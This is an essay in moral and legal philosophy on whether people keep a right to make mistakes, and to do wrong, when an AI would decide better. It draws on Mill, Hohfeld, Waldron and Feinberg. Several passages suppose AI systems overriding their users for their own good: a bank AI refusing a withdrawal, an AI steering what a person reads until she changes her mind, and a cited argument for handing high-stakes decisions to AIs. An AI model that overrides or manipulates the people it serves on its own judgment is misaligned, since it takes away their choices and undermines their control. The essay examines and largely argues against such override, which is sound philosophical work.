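# Self-determination and a right to err when an AI would decide better

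## The question and the terms it needs

A right to err is a claim that others not take over or block a person's choice merely because it is a mistake. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers adults in England and Wales who may be unable to decide for themselves, protects something close to this right by barring anyone from treating a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *General comment No. 1* (2014), told states that safeguards against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

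Self-determination is the broader idea behind such rules. It means a person's control of their own life, or a political community's control of its own institutions and policies. Philosophers and lawyers developed both ideas with human rivals in mind, such as a doctor who knows more medicine or a governor who claims to know more about governing. It is not obvious whether these claims to control also hold against an AI that decides better than the person concerned.

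*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, lists underexplored problems, including when a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of that user's longer-term good. In a guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, and that this would go much better than keeping humans in control.

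Four cases make the question concrete.

A patient has a cancer that surgery would probably cure. The hospital's AI recommends the operation. She listens, understands the forecast and refuses.

A driver owns a car that can drive itself and that crashes less often than he does. He keeps the wheel.

The residents of a city vote down a budget that an AI drafted, although for the same taxes it would give them more of the schools, clinics and road repairs they say they want.

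A weapons operator works with a targeting system that distinguishes combatants from civilians more accurately than she can. The system classifies a truck as civilian. She overrides it and fires on the truck.

In all four cases the AI would have chosen better, but a human made the choice. The cases differ in who bears the consequences. The patient suffers from her own mistake. The driver's mistake also affects other people on the road, and the residents who voted for the budget have to live without it along with everyone else. The operator may suffer nothing, while the people in the truck die.

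### The argument

The case for letting the patient decide has four premises:

1. A person of ordinary capacity has a claim that others not take over choices about their own life.
2. The claim covers bad choices.
3. The person does not lose the claim because someone else would choose better.
4. An AI is no different in this from any other better chooser.

So the person may keep the choice, even when an AI would choose better.

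The first premise depends on a capacity threshold, the minimum ability to understand and weigh a decision that gives a person standing to make it. Anyone who meets the threshold has that standing, even if someone else is far more capable. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* accordingly state that a person with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". An adult who merely knows less than a highly capable AI still meets the threshold, and so is not in the position of a small child, who falls short of it.

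The UN committee rejects the threshold. In its view, tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information fall unfairly on disabled people and assume that one person can see accurately into another's mind. Theresia Degener, a member of the committee, said in a UN Geneva (2014) press release that people with cognitive impairments must get support in making decisions and that others must not decide for them, even in their supposed best interests. If the committee is right, the first premise is too narrow, but that gives no support for overriding the patient, who meets the threshold anyway.

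It is hard to deny the second premise without depriving the first of its content. Hardly anyone wants to block a choice they think is good, so a claim that covered only good choices would rarely protect anyone from interference.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), most theorists agree that a person's claim gives others a reason of this kind. On this reading, the third premise bars the hospital from operating on the ground that its AI chooses better than she does. It does not make her claim absolute, because the hospital might still have other grounds for acting against her wishes, for example if her disease were about to spread through the ward.

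The fourth premise looks like a formality, but some people would contest it. Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, writing on AI and practical wisdom, report the critic's question of why we should not simply defer to an AI's judgement, especially once it is superintelligent. A superintelligent adviser would be further ahead of us than a good doctor is, but the third premise already covers leads of any size, so the critic is really disputing that premise. The range of decisions the adviser makes better does seem to matter. A doctor knows better about medicine, while *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines a vastly more intelligent AI that decides what people eat for dinner, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote. A rule that let better choosers take over would have left people most of their decisions when such choosers were scarce, but would leave them very few with such an AI available,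 which makes it more important to settle whether the claim holds.

The people in that scenario give up their choices willingly, and there is already evidence of milder versions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes exchanges, some running past 200 turns, in which users asked the AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were "okay" and adopted its verdicts as their own standards. That may be bad for them, but it does not breach the right to err, because nobody took the choice away. The argument above covers only override, where one decider replaces another's choice, and not whether a person is wise to defer.

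### Two extensions

As it stands, the argument covers the patient and perhaps nobody else. It does not automatically extend from persons to communities such as the city. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that what people call self-government is not the government of each by himself, "but of each by all the rest". If a resident votes for the AI's budget and loses, her neighbours have made the mistake for her. A city's claim to err therefore needs a separate justification. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, offers a possible one, that a society's autonomy requires the society itself to authorise certain decisions. A better budget from an AI would not provide that authorisation.

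The other extension is from errors that hurt the chooser to errors that hurt other people. The first premise covers choices about one's own life, but the operator's choice is about the lives of the people in the truck. They are third parties, who bear the effects of a choice they neither made nor agreed to. If she has any claim to be left alone with her decision, it must be a different claim from the patient's. The driver's case is mixed, because where he goes and how he gets there are his own business, but his errors can also hurt the cyclist beside him.

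### Liberty and claim-right

The conclusion of the argument is that the person "may" keep the choice, but "may" is ambiguous. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld cleared up this ambiguity early in the twentieth century by distinguishing several relations that lawyers all called "a right". Two of them matter here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them as follows. A has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. A has a claim, or claim-right, that B do something or refrain from it if and only if B has a duty to A to do so or refrain. In this argument, a claim-right would give other people a duty to keep out of the person's choice.

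Liberties and claims can exist without each other. Hohfeld illustrated this with a salad. Suppose its owners tell a guest to eat it if he can, but do not promise to leave him alone while he tries. The guest has a liberty to eat it but no claim against interference, so an owner who holds on to the dish does him no wrong. Now suppose a salad's owner has promised a friend never to eat it. The owner has lost the liberty to eat it, at least as far as the friend is concerned, but the friend must still leave the salad alone because the owner keeps his claim against him.

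The patient can be in the same position as that owner. Suppose she promised her daughter that she would accept whatever treatment offered the best chance. By refusing surgery, she breaks that promise and does something she has a duty not to do, but the surgeon still must not operate. Raz made the general point that a person who says "I have a right to do it" is claiming that the other person has a duty not to interfere, which leaves open whether the act is wrong. Jeremy Waldron's thesis that people can have a right to do wrong depends on this distinction.

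The operator's case is the reverse. Her rules of engagement may give her a liberty to fire on trucks that she judges hostile, but it does not follow that the army owes it to her not to interfere. If the army builds a lock into the weapon that stops her firing when the system reports civilians, she may have no more grounds for complaint than the guest at the salad bowl.

A claim also needs someone who owes the duty. The argument doesn't depend on the separate puzzle of whether an AI can owe anyone a duty, because the carmaker, the state, or the hospital that would act on the AI's recommendation can owe it.

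### The harm principle

The best-known rule for when others may step in is Mill's harm principle, which says that people may use compulsion against an adult only to stop him from harming someone else. His own good, physical or moral, does not justify it. The rule covers compulsion by law and by the pressure of public opinion. Mill thought that others may still reason with a person, plead with him and press unsolicited advice on him, so long as he remains the final judge. The hospital's AI may therefore argue with the patient as hard as honesty allows, but it may not schedule the operation without his consent.

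Mill wrote that once a person's conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interfering would do more good than harm becomes a matter for discussion. A "definite risk" of damage is enough, so the driver falls within society's jurisdiction, though the strength of the case against him depends on the crash figures. A passenger who knows the odds and gets in anyway is different, because Mill's protected sphere includes conduct that affects others with their free and undeceived consent. As for the operator, Mill held that a person ought not to be free to do as he likes "in acting for another". He had in mind the power of husbands and parents, but his reason, that the state must keep watch over the use of any power it allows, applies to anyone who holds power over other people.

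Mill supports the patient less than he appears to. He based his case on utility rather than abstract right, and two of his main arguments are about who knows best. He wrote that the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances that immeasurably surpass anyone else's, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly. These were good arguments against meddling by other people in Mill's day, but they have little force against an AI that forecasts the patient's future satisfaction better than she can. Mill also argued that a person's own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Kantians object that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them as mere means to their own good. The third premise has to rest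 on considerations like these, since it can no longer rest on the patient's superior self-knowledge.

### Imprudence, factual mistake and moral wrong

"Mistake" covers failures that call for different responses. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If he does not know about the danger, he is making a factual mistake, and if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. This hardly restricts his liberty, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If he knows that the bridge is dangerous, though not certain to collapse, and wants to cross anyway, others may only warn him. He may be imprudent, meaning that he is choosing badly for himself despite knowing the danger, but Mill thought that nobody else could judge whether his motive was worth the risk.

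The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism draws the same line with a man at a window. If he jumps because he believes that he will float to the ground, a person who accepts interference only with factual mistakes may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, that person may not. (Many readers will want to grab him in both cases. Those who would are what philosophers call strong paternalists, at least about windows.)

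So it matters why the patient refuses. If she wrongly believes that the surgery would leave her unable to speak, someone should correct her. There is time to talk, so her mistake does not justify operating against her will. If she understands everything and gives up the better odds because she dreads hospitals, she is at worst imprudent, and the right to err mainly protects choices of this sort. In the driver's case there may be no time to talk. Automatic braking for a pedestrian he has not seen is justified in the same way as the passer-by's intervention at Mill's bridge, because the driver does not want to hit the pedestrian, just as the man did not want to fall in the river. Preventing him from driving at all needs a different justification.

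The third kind of failure is a moral wrong, in which the chooser violates a duty to someone. It can occur without imprudence or ignorance. The city would commit a moral wrong if its majority rejected the budget to keep clinics out of a poor district, even if doing so served the majority's interests. The operator's case is harder to classify. If she fires because she sincerely believes the truck is a rocket carrier, she makes a factual error. But that error may well be a moral failure too, because it concerns whether she is killing civilians and she makes it after a more accurate judge has told her otherwise.

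### What "more competent" means

Here, an AI is more competent than a person if it does better by a standard that person accepts. Nir Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes mistakes by a standard within a person's own evaluative outlook from mistakes by a standard wholly outside it. This comparison uses the first kind of standard. If the hospital's AI maximised years of life and the patient cared more about spending the spring at home, she could reply that it was choosing by somebody else's priorities and so was not choosing better. The case is harder if the AI understands what she cares about and would get her more of it. The operator and her army already profess a standard, which is to hit combatants and spare civilians. The city's residents want different things, so "better" can only mean better by priorities that most of them share.

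Assuming that the AI would decide better by the person's own standard is generous, because that standard combines the AI's skill with the fit between its values and the person's, and the AI is supposed to come out ahead overall. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats skill and fit as separate quantities, and argues that enough skill can make delegation sensible even when the fit is imperfect. But the paper addresses only when it is rational for someone to hand over a decision. Even if the patient has a reason to delegate, the hospital still lacks permission to do so on her behalf.

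Such a generous assumption about the AI is meant to set aside doubts about its reliability. The familiar reasons for keeping a human in charge are that the system may err, may have absorbed a bias, or may be pursuing something nobody asked for. These are good reasons where they are true, but they weaken as the system improves, and anyone who relies on them alone is committed to letting it decide once it is good enough. A right to err, if there is one, would hold even then.

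Under this assumption, a patient who refuses because she thinks the AI unreliable is making a factual mistake, and the right response is to show her its record. The hard case is the patient who has seen the record, believes it, and still wants to decide for herself. She may simply care about being the one who chooses. If so, the standard used to compare her with the AI has to exclude that concern. Otherwise the AI could never do better than she does on that count, and we would have settled the question in her favour through our definition of competence, without arguing for it.

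## A right to do wrong

A right to err protects people who choose badly. In *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended a stronger right, to do what is morally wrong. Most of his examples are fairly minor. A lottery winner spends everything on himself and gives nothing to charity. A man on a train rudely rebuffs a stranger. Someone works for an organisation with racist leanings, or competes in a race-segregated sporting event. Waldron thought we can call each act wrong and still hold that nobody may stop it.

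An AI might be better than people at forecasting tumours and crashes, and also at telling right from wrong. If people had no right to do wrong, they would lose their claim to make their own mistakes whenever the AI correctly judged a choice immoral.

The idea of a right to do wrong is older than Waldron's article. Mautner (1993) found it clearly stated in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson. Course notes from Pomona College distinguish two versions of the idea in Waldron's article. The weak thesis is that there can be a right to do wrong, and the strong thesis is that there must be one, given what rights are like.

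### Why the idea is not a contradiction

The distinction between liberties and claim-rights removes the apparent contradiction. The lottery winner may lack the liberty to spend everything on himself and still have a claim that nobody stop him. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, points out that the winner can even say so himself: "I shouldn't be doing this, and you shouldn't stop me." This sounds brazen, but it is consistent as long as other people are not automatically permitted to enforce against him whatever he ought to enforce against himself.

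Some philosophers rule out a right to do wrong by definition. Edmundson (2004), in *A Right to Do Wrong?*, describes a common proposal on which a moral right combines a claim against interference with doing something, a claim against interference with not doing it, and permissions to do either. Nobody could have a right in this sense to do wrong, because it would include permission to do it. But this only fixes how we use the word "right". The lottery winner might still have the claims without the permission, and the claims are what keep other people from taking over his choice.

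Others treat either the right or the wrong in such cases as "prima facie", meaning that it seems real at first but may turn out not to be. Waldron replied that his examples involve genuine rights to do genuinely wrong things.

Waldron claims that familiar rights, such as those over one's property or speech, cover some wrong acts along with many good and indifferent ones. This claim does not require a general right to do wrong, which Wright shows would defeat itself. Interfering with someone's right is wrong, so a general right to do wrong would protect the interference too.

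In Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, notes on a class discussion of the article, a student called Suzie objects that a man who says racist things may have a right not to be bludgeoned for it without having a right to say them, since other people are still free to talk over him until nobody can hear him. Suzie was right that a claim against one kind of interference is not a claim against every kind. The lottery winner has a claim against people who would seize the money or threaten him into giving it away, but that claim does not protect him from argument or his neighbours' contempt.

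### Would permissible choices be enough?

Waldron's case for the strong thesis starts from the purpose of rights. Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of Mark Osiel's book of that name, sums it up with ice cream: rights would not truly protect our autonomy if they covered only choices like chocolate versus vanilla. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Rights protect ranges of choice that matter to a person's shaping of their own life.
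2. Every act is obligatory, impermissible or morally indifferent.
3. When one act is obligatory, every alternative is impermissible, so a right that protected only the obligatory act would leave nothing to choose.
4. A right that protected only indifferent acts would leave what Waldron called "the banalities and trivia of human life".
5. So rights that protect important choices must protect some impermissible acts.

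Wright objects that the list of three kinds of act leaves out acts that we have some moral reason to do but no duty to do, such as being polite to strangers. Once we add these, a person can choose between a good act and a neutral one without either being wrong. Morally neutral choices are also not always trivial. Wright's example is someone who becomes a philosopher instead of joining the family business.

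Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, raises similar objections to the strong thesis. People can make morally significant choices and develop their characters without any right to do wrong, as long as some of the acts open to them are morally better than others. Even a choice between morally indifferent options can help shape who someone is if the options differ enough in other ways. These objections defeat the argument as Waldron gave it.

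### Bad acts that break no duty

Bolinger's objection depends on some acts being morally worse than others and still permissible. Philosophers call an act suberogatory if it is bad to do but not forbidden, by analogy with supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not obligatory. Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, discuss two kinds of case from the philosopher Julia Driver. In one, a train passenger takes a window seat knowing that this will stop a happy couple from sitting together. He is within his rights, and giving up the seat would go beyond his duty, but taking it seems worse than neutral. In the other, a woman who once had a friend's help in moving house refuses to help with the friend's own move, although she is free that day. She had no obligation to return the favour, but her refusal is still somehow bad.

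If the lottery winner and the rude man on the train behave badly but within the limits of what morality permits, Waldron's examples show less than he thought, since hardly anyone would deny that people may do this. Enoch (2002), in *A right to violate one's duty*, defends the bolder claim that moral rights sometimes protect acts that are really wrong. He thinks that taking moral rights seriously means accepting this.

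Hallie Rose Liberto, whose 2012 article Atkins and Nance criticise, denies that there are any suberogatory acts. She thinks Driver's cases are either neutral or impermissible once we fill in the details. If the couple are spending their last hours together before one of them goes to war, taking the seat is impermissible. She calls this a mere wrong, an impermissible act that violates nobody's rights. On her account, other people have a moral reason to prevent rights violations, such as physically harming a child. They need not have any reason to prevent a mere wrong, such as needlessly telling an obese child that he is fat, and they have a reason not to interfere with it.

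Atkins and Nance reply that it is hard to see how an act could be impermissible if nobody had any reason to prevent it. They add that the same reasoning would eliminate heroism, since we could say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades fulfils a "mere duty", an obligation that nobody has any reason to make him fulfil. They find it more natural to say that there is always some reason to prevent an impermissible act, though stronger reasons may override that reason.

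This is a good objection to Liberto, but Waldron and Enoch can accept the more natural account. They can say the lottery winner's stinginess gives other people a reason to step in, and that his claim-right defeats that reason. They can also keep the distinction between mere wrongs and rights violations if they draw it by whether the act breaches a duty owed to someone.

The patient who promised her daughter that she would accept the treatment most likely to help is a better example for Enoch than the lottery winner. She has a duty to keep that promise, so breaking it is worse than taking a window seat, but the surgeon still may not operate on her against her will. So at least one right protects a breach of duty, whether or not autonomy in general depends on such rights.

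### Why protect a wrong choice from a better judge?

Rights cover whole classes of acts. Suppose a woman joins a racist march. According to Wright, whether an onlooker may stop her depends on whether marching falls under free expression, not on whether this march will do her any good. If she were about to incite the crowd to burn down a synagogue, her speech would fall outside the right. But if free expression matters because it helps people direct their own lives, and this march will only narrow her life, why shouldn't the onlooker stop her?

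Wright answers that people are fallible and biased. To stop the marcher for the sake of her own autonomy, the onlooker has to work out how marching would affect someone quite unlike him and predict how she would react to being stopped, without letting his disgust at her cause sway him. He will probably get some of this wrong, so people do better with general rights that settle in advance which choices to leave alone.

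Wright allows that an omniscient and benevolent God might know exactly when to interfere. Wright also concedes that interference would be justified if we could be certain that it would neither damage the person's autonomy nor, by breaking the rule, weaken the habits that protect everyone else. An AI is not omniscient, but the better it judges, the weaker this defence is against its interference. The point about habits may still hold, because people who see an AI override one marcher may become more willing to override others. But that is a reason for a cautious policy, and it gives the marcher herself little ground for complaint.

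Bolinger's explanation of why we believe in a right to do wrong has the same weakness. She traces the belief to a principle of caution, by which people hold back when they are unsure because wrongly interfering and wrongly holding back carry different risks. If that were the whole explanation, our reluctance to interfere should fade as we become more certain, but it doesn't seem to in the patient's case. Even if the surgeon is sure that the patient made the promise, that breaking it is wrong and that the operation would save her, he still must not operate.

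Herstein (2012), in *Defending the right to do wrong*, describes the right as one against the enforcement of duty. He bases it on what he calls autonomous moral self-constitution, in which people form their own moral character through their own choices. This defence does not depend on anyone's ignorance. An AI that transferred the lottery winner's money to a charity would help the charity, but it would not make him generous. Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron’s Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, notes that qualities such as bravery and truthfulness seem to require that the person could have chosen differently.

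But being able to do wrong is different from having a claim that others let you. A soldier can be brave in an army that imprisons deserters. And if Bolinger is right, the lottery winner could show generosity or meanness while choosing only among permissible acts. Herstein grants that some objections reduce how much the autonomy argument weighs and how often it applies, but he denies that any of them shows the right to be incoherent. This seems fair, since the argument does give people a reason to want some protected room for wrongdoing. How much room depends on how valuable it is to make one's own choices, which is a larger question.

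### Where the claim stops

In a 1983 reply to Waldron, William Galston confined the thesis to wrongs that violate nobody's rights. Wellman (2021), in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, accepts that people have a claim against interference with their suberogatory acts (bad but permissible ones), but not with acts that violate others' rights. He extends this limit to states. Four increasingly serious cases test the limit.

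A lottery winner who wants to waste his prize on a racehorse may have a moral duty to give some of it away, but no particular charity has a right to the money, so nobody may take it from him. If he owes child support, his child has a claim to part of the prize, and a court may collect it even if he would rather buy the racehorse.

A patient who refuses life-saving treatment mainly harms herself. She may owe it to herself to live, but Muñoz argues in *What We Owe to Ourselves* that people consent to their own actions, which makes rights against oneself unlike the rights of an unwilling stranger. Barilan, a physician, defends her protection on narrower grounds. He holds that competent people who make irrational and immoral choices have only the negative liberty to be left alone, and that suppressing those choices by force offends human dignity. On that view, her right to refuse surgery does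 not entitle her to the hospital's help in pursuing a useless remedy.

The mother's promise to her daughter complicates Galston's limit. The daughter has a claim that her mother keep her word, so the refusal violates the daughter's right. If every rights violation cancelled the wrongdoer's protection, the surgeon could now operate. He can't, because a promise about treatment gives the daughter grounds for complaint but no authority over her mother's body. We therefore have to ask both whether an act violates a right and what the violation entitles people to do.

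Suppose a man is about to tell a dinner party that his friend once spent time in prison, which he had sworn to keep secret. The friend may interrupt him, and perhaps a court could stop him from publishing the story. Neither would wrong him, because he had no right to reveal the secret. The friend still may not lock him in a cellar, because that would violate his right against imprisonment, which doesn't depend on what he was about to say. Suzie's distinction applies here too, and it marks where the right to do wrong ends. The man keeps his claims against excessive force, but he has no claim to make this choice without interference.

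In the last case, a man raises a gun to shoot a stranger who threatens nobody. He has no claim against interference. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, observes that a person's right not to have their nose broken permits others to defend them against the attempt, and a right not to be shot permits much more forceful defence. Any passer-by or AI able to knock the gun away may do so.

Self-constitution alone cannot explain this limit. Killing a stranger would shape the gunman's character far more than anything the lottery winner does with his money, so if only character counted, the killing would deserve more protection than the lottery winner's meanness. Fallibility explains the limit better, since attempted murder is clearly wrong and usually easy to recognise. But a good enough judge could be just as sure that the lottery winner is behaving badly, and fallibility would then be no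 reason to treat the two cases differently.

Callaghan proposes another test, under which moral rights protect only acts that people can reasonably disagree about. This would exclude the shooting, but also any other act that is wrong beyond reasonable dispute, even if it violated nobody's rights. A very capable AI might settle many moral disputes that now seem open, and each one it settled would shrink the range of things people could do without interference.

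Galston's limit, with the refinement about what each right licenses, handles all four cases best. The stranger's life, for example, is not part of the gunman's life to shape. The limit is weakest in the case of the man who lets a toddler drown to save his expensive suit. Liberto classes this as a mere wrong, which implies that other people may have no reason to make him help, but surely they do. Atkins and Nance suggest that the toddler may have a moral right to be helped, which would rescue the limit, but we need some independent basis for saying so. If we credit the toddler with a right only because we want to let others shove the man towards the water, the limit explains nothing. A related problem appears in *Rights to Do Wrongs* (2023). This chapter accepts significant rights to do wrong but rejects the view that only other people's equal liberty can justify restricting a person's rights,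 partly because that view is indeterminate.

The alternative is that high enough stakes justify preventing even a mere wrong. That would permit the shove, but also seizing the lottery winner's money if it could save enough lives. Someone who wants both to protect the winner and to save the toddler has good reason to prefer a right to easy rescue.

### Honest mistakes and knowing wrongs

Waldron's examples often leave it unclear whether the wrongdoer knows that he is doing wrong. Wright revises them to make this knowledge clear: the lottery winner squanders his prize in front of desperately needy people, a lobbyist manipulates voters for a cause she herself thinks immoral, and a man jeers at someone recently bereaved. Wright finds that the intuition that people have a right to do wrong begins to weaken in such cases, and gives two arguments for protecting honest mistakes more strongly than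 knowing wrongdoing.

In one argument, the person's own view counts as evidence. If she sincerely thinks her act is right and important to her, an observer who disagrees may have missed something about her situation. This is less likely if she agrees that the act is wrong and bad for her. In Wright's example, a recovering alcoholic orders a drink in front of a friend who knows she publicly promised to abstain. The friend has a better case for stepping in than a stranger who merely suspects she has a problem. But this reason for protecting honest mistakes more than knowing wrongs depends on the observer being likely to miss things. If an AI understands her situation better than she does, her disagreement is much weaker evidence that the AI has erred.

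The other argument holds even if the AI is the better judge. Wright appeals to the liberal principle that any restriction on a person must be justifiable to that person. Stopping a harmless act solely because it is wrong is therefore justified only if the person who wants to do it knows that it is wrong. An AI that knows this can explain its reasons, but if she listens and remains unconvinced, stopping her is still unjustified. Wright counts people who do not care whether their act is wrong among those who do not know that it is, so the principle would, awkwardly, protect them more than people who have a guilty conscience.

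The strength of someone's claim against being stopped also depends on what the honest mistake is about. In *Excuse without Exculpation*, Sliwa separates ignorance of ordinary facts from mistakes about morality. Someone who serves a slice of cake without knowing that it is poisoned makes the first kind of mistake and, like the man at Mill's bridge, has a very weak claim against being stopped. Someone who knows all the facts but wrongly believes that he owes nothing to charity has a stronger claim, because taking his money would defeat the choice he actually made.

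The same is true of the lottery winner who knows that he is being mean. His choice is as much his own as the sincere man's, and perhaps more so, because he knew it was mean when he made it. If the right rests on self-constitution, it is hard to see why he should have less protection. So among wrongs that violate nobody's rights, factual mistakes have the weakest claim to protection, and a sincere moral mistake differs less from a knowing wrong than Wright suggests.

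Others may stop a person from violating someone's rights even if he sincerely believes he is acting rightly. A gunman might honestly believe that the stranger in front of him is an assassin. That belief might reduce his blame, but the stranger has done nothing to lose his right not to be shot, and a passer-by who knows the truth may still knock the gun away.

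## Why choosing for oneself might matter more than choosing well

A right to err is worth having only if it matters that people make their own choices. Philosophers have offered three main reasons to think it does. The first is that choosing for oneself is useful, because people who run their own lives tend to get better results and to learn from bad ones. The second is that a good life includes authorship, which means making choices that come from one's own judgement and values. The third is that each person is sovereign over their own affairs and may settle them whatever the results.

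When the alternative to choosing for oneself was to let a meddling neighbour or an official choose, a defender of liberty could use all three arguments at once. When the alternative is an AI that decides better, we have to consider them separately. Suppose a woman wants to use her savings to open a restaurant. Her bank's AI, whose forecasts are extremely accurate, tells her that the restaurant will almost certainly close within two years, and that by her own standards she would do better to keep her job and cook for friends. She believes the forecast and asks for her money anyway. Nobody else stands to lose. May the bank refuse for her own good?

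### Choosing as a means

Mill's *On Liberty* contains several arguments of this kind. His claim that people know their own feelings and circumstances best has little force against a good enough forecaster, and some related arguments also fail. In his fourth chapter, Mill adds that a person cares far more about his own well-being than anyone else does, which is a good reason to distrust an indifferent official. But the AI in this example chooses better by the restaurateur's own standard, so its motives, if it has any, are not making its choices worse for her.

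In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill compares a life to a coat. A coat fits a man only if it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and a life, Mill argues, is harder to fit. This is a strong argument against making everyone follow the same customs, but not against an AI that fits its decisions to each person. It might even be a reason to let such an AI decide.

Mill also thought that the errors a person makes against advice do less harm than letting others constrain him for his own good. Insofar as this is a prediction about whose errors do more harm, it would be false if those others judged well enough what was good for him.

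The argument from learning is harder to answer. "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used," Mill wrote, and a woman whose restaurant fails will know more about money, business partners and herself. But an AI that decided better than she did would take this learning into account. A parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle lets go of the saddle, knowing the child may scrape a knee. The AI would likewise allow mistakes that teach a lot and block those that teach little or do too much harm. The restaurateur could then err only when the AI thought it good for her, as a pupil can, and this would give her no claim against the bank. Nor does the argument support the patient who refuses surgery, because if her mistake kills her, she cannot learn from it.

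Mill hoped that other people would also learn from what he called "experiments of living". That benefit may still matter when an AI would choose better. An AI's forecasts draw partly on lives that people have already led, and if everyone followed them, nobody would find out how the alternatives turn out. But this gives society a reason to want some people to open unlikely restaurants without giving this woman a claim to open hers. It would equally support pushing a more cautious cook into the business.

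In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the ordinary people of his day for them. He grants that a person might follow some good path, safe from harm, without using his own judgement, but asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" By this point Mill no longer treats choice as a means. He thinks that a person who judges and chooses lives better than one who follows a guide, even if both reach the same outcome.

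### Authorship

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. The person is only part author because circumstances shape everyone's life in ways that nobody controls. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2023) contrasts the part author with someone who is merely the passive protagonist of their life story.

For Raz, authorship takes more than making choices. A person also needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to keep him alive. The man can decide little more than whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. An AI that made every large decision and left people the small ones would put them in a similar position, though a much more comfortable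 one.

A person can be the author of a choice even if someone else would have chosen better. Enoch discusses nudges, which steer people without forcing them, for example by putting the salad at eye level and the fries lower down. He observes that nudges seem troubling even when other people know what is good for him, and even when he agrees that the salad is better but lacks the willpower to take it. The risk that the nudger is wrong therefore cannot be the only reason nudges seem troubling.

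Enoch distinguishes two values within autonomy: non-alienation, which means that a person's life fits their deep commitments, and having the final say. In his example, a committed dieter reaches for a dessert and his son takes it away. This brings the father's life closer to his commitments but deprives him of the final say. The bank's AI would do much the same if the restaurateur cared most deeply about financial security.

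Enoch argues that full autonomy also requires a person's life to fit their commitments because they had the final say. He imagines that he keeps kosher but struggles to resist bacon, and that a cafeteria owner helps him by moving it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, and he does what he most deeply wants. But a good explanation of why he kept kosher at lunch now has to include the owner's help. Similarly, if an AI arranged what the restaurateur read until she changed her mind and kept her job, she would still have the final say and a life she values, but she would be less fully the author of that life.

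So making one's own choices can matter even when someone else would choose better, but defenders of this view still need to account for bad choices. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A restaurant is a good thing to pursue, even unwisely, but someone who gambles away his wages every Friday may get nothing from it, not even fun. Raz still opposed using the criminal law to coerce people in many such cases, partly because imprisoning someone takes away nearly all his choices along with the bad one. An AI could decline a single bet and leave the rest of the gambler's life alone, so this reason for tolerating worthless choices becomes much weaker.

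Another problem is that if authorship is simply one good among others, a greater good can outweigh it. Autonomy comes in degrees, as Enoch notes, so a gain in authorship can also outweigh a loss of it. If the surgeon operates on the patient against her will, the patient loses control of one very important decision and gains perhaps thirty years in which to make others. Someone who wanted her life to contain as much authorship as possible might well operate. To resist this, we have to say that other people must respect her authorship and not try to increase it on her behalf. That seems right, but it is a claim about what other people may do to her, and the value of an authored life is not enough to establish it. Enoch mentions that people usually treat autonomy both as a value and as a source of limits on intervention, and he mostly discusses the value.

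Enoch's remark about archers bears on how much a person should give up for authorship of her own life. The full achievement in archery is to hit the bullseye through skill rather than luck, but he thinks it would be fetishistic for an archer to accept a lower chance of hitting it just to make a hit more of an achievement. The same reasoning applies to much of what the restaurateur does. She wants good fish, and if the AI picks better suppliers than she does, she should probably let it. The reasoning applies less well to whether she opens a restaurant at all, because the bullseye is there whoever shoots at it, whereas part of what she wants is to have made something of her life by her own decision.

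### Sovereignty

In *Harm to Self* (1986), part of a four-volume work on the limits of the criminal law, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person to an independent state. If a well-run country invaded a badly run neighbour to fix its railways, punctual trains would not answer the neighbour's complaint. Feinberg thought the same about individuals. The life that a rash person endangers is his own, and for that reason he must be the one to decide, provided the decision does not directly involve other people's interests. Feinberg refused to derive this right from the person's own good, and he also refused to weigh the two against each other. (Enoch calls having the final say "sovereignty" too, but he means a value, and Feinberg means a right.)

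Feinberg's argument does not depend on who chooses better, so an AI that chooses better does not weaken it. A critic may find this suspicious, since saying that the restaurateur may decide because it is her life can sound like merely restating the conclusion more firmly.

But sovereignty explains things that the other grounds explain poorly. A patient's consent permits a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault, even though the medical result is the same. If he operates by force and she lives happily for another thirty years, she may be glad to be alive and still say that he wronged her. If choosing were only a means to good results, those results would justify the operation. It would also be justified if authorship were only a good to add up, because the surgery gave her thirty more years of directing her own life.

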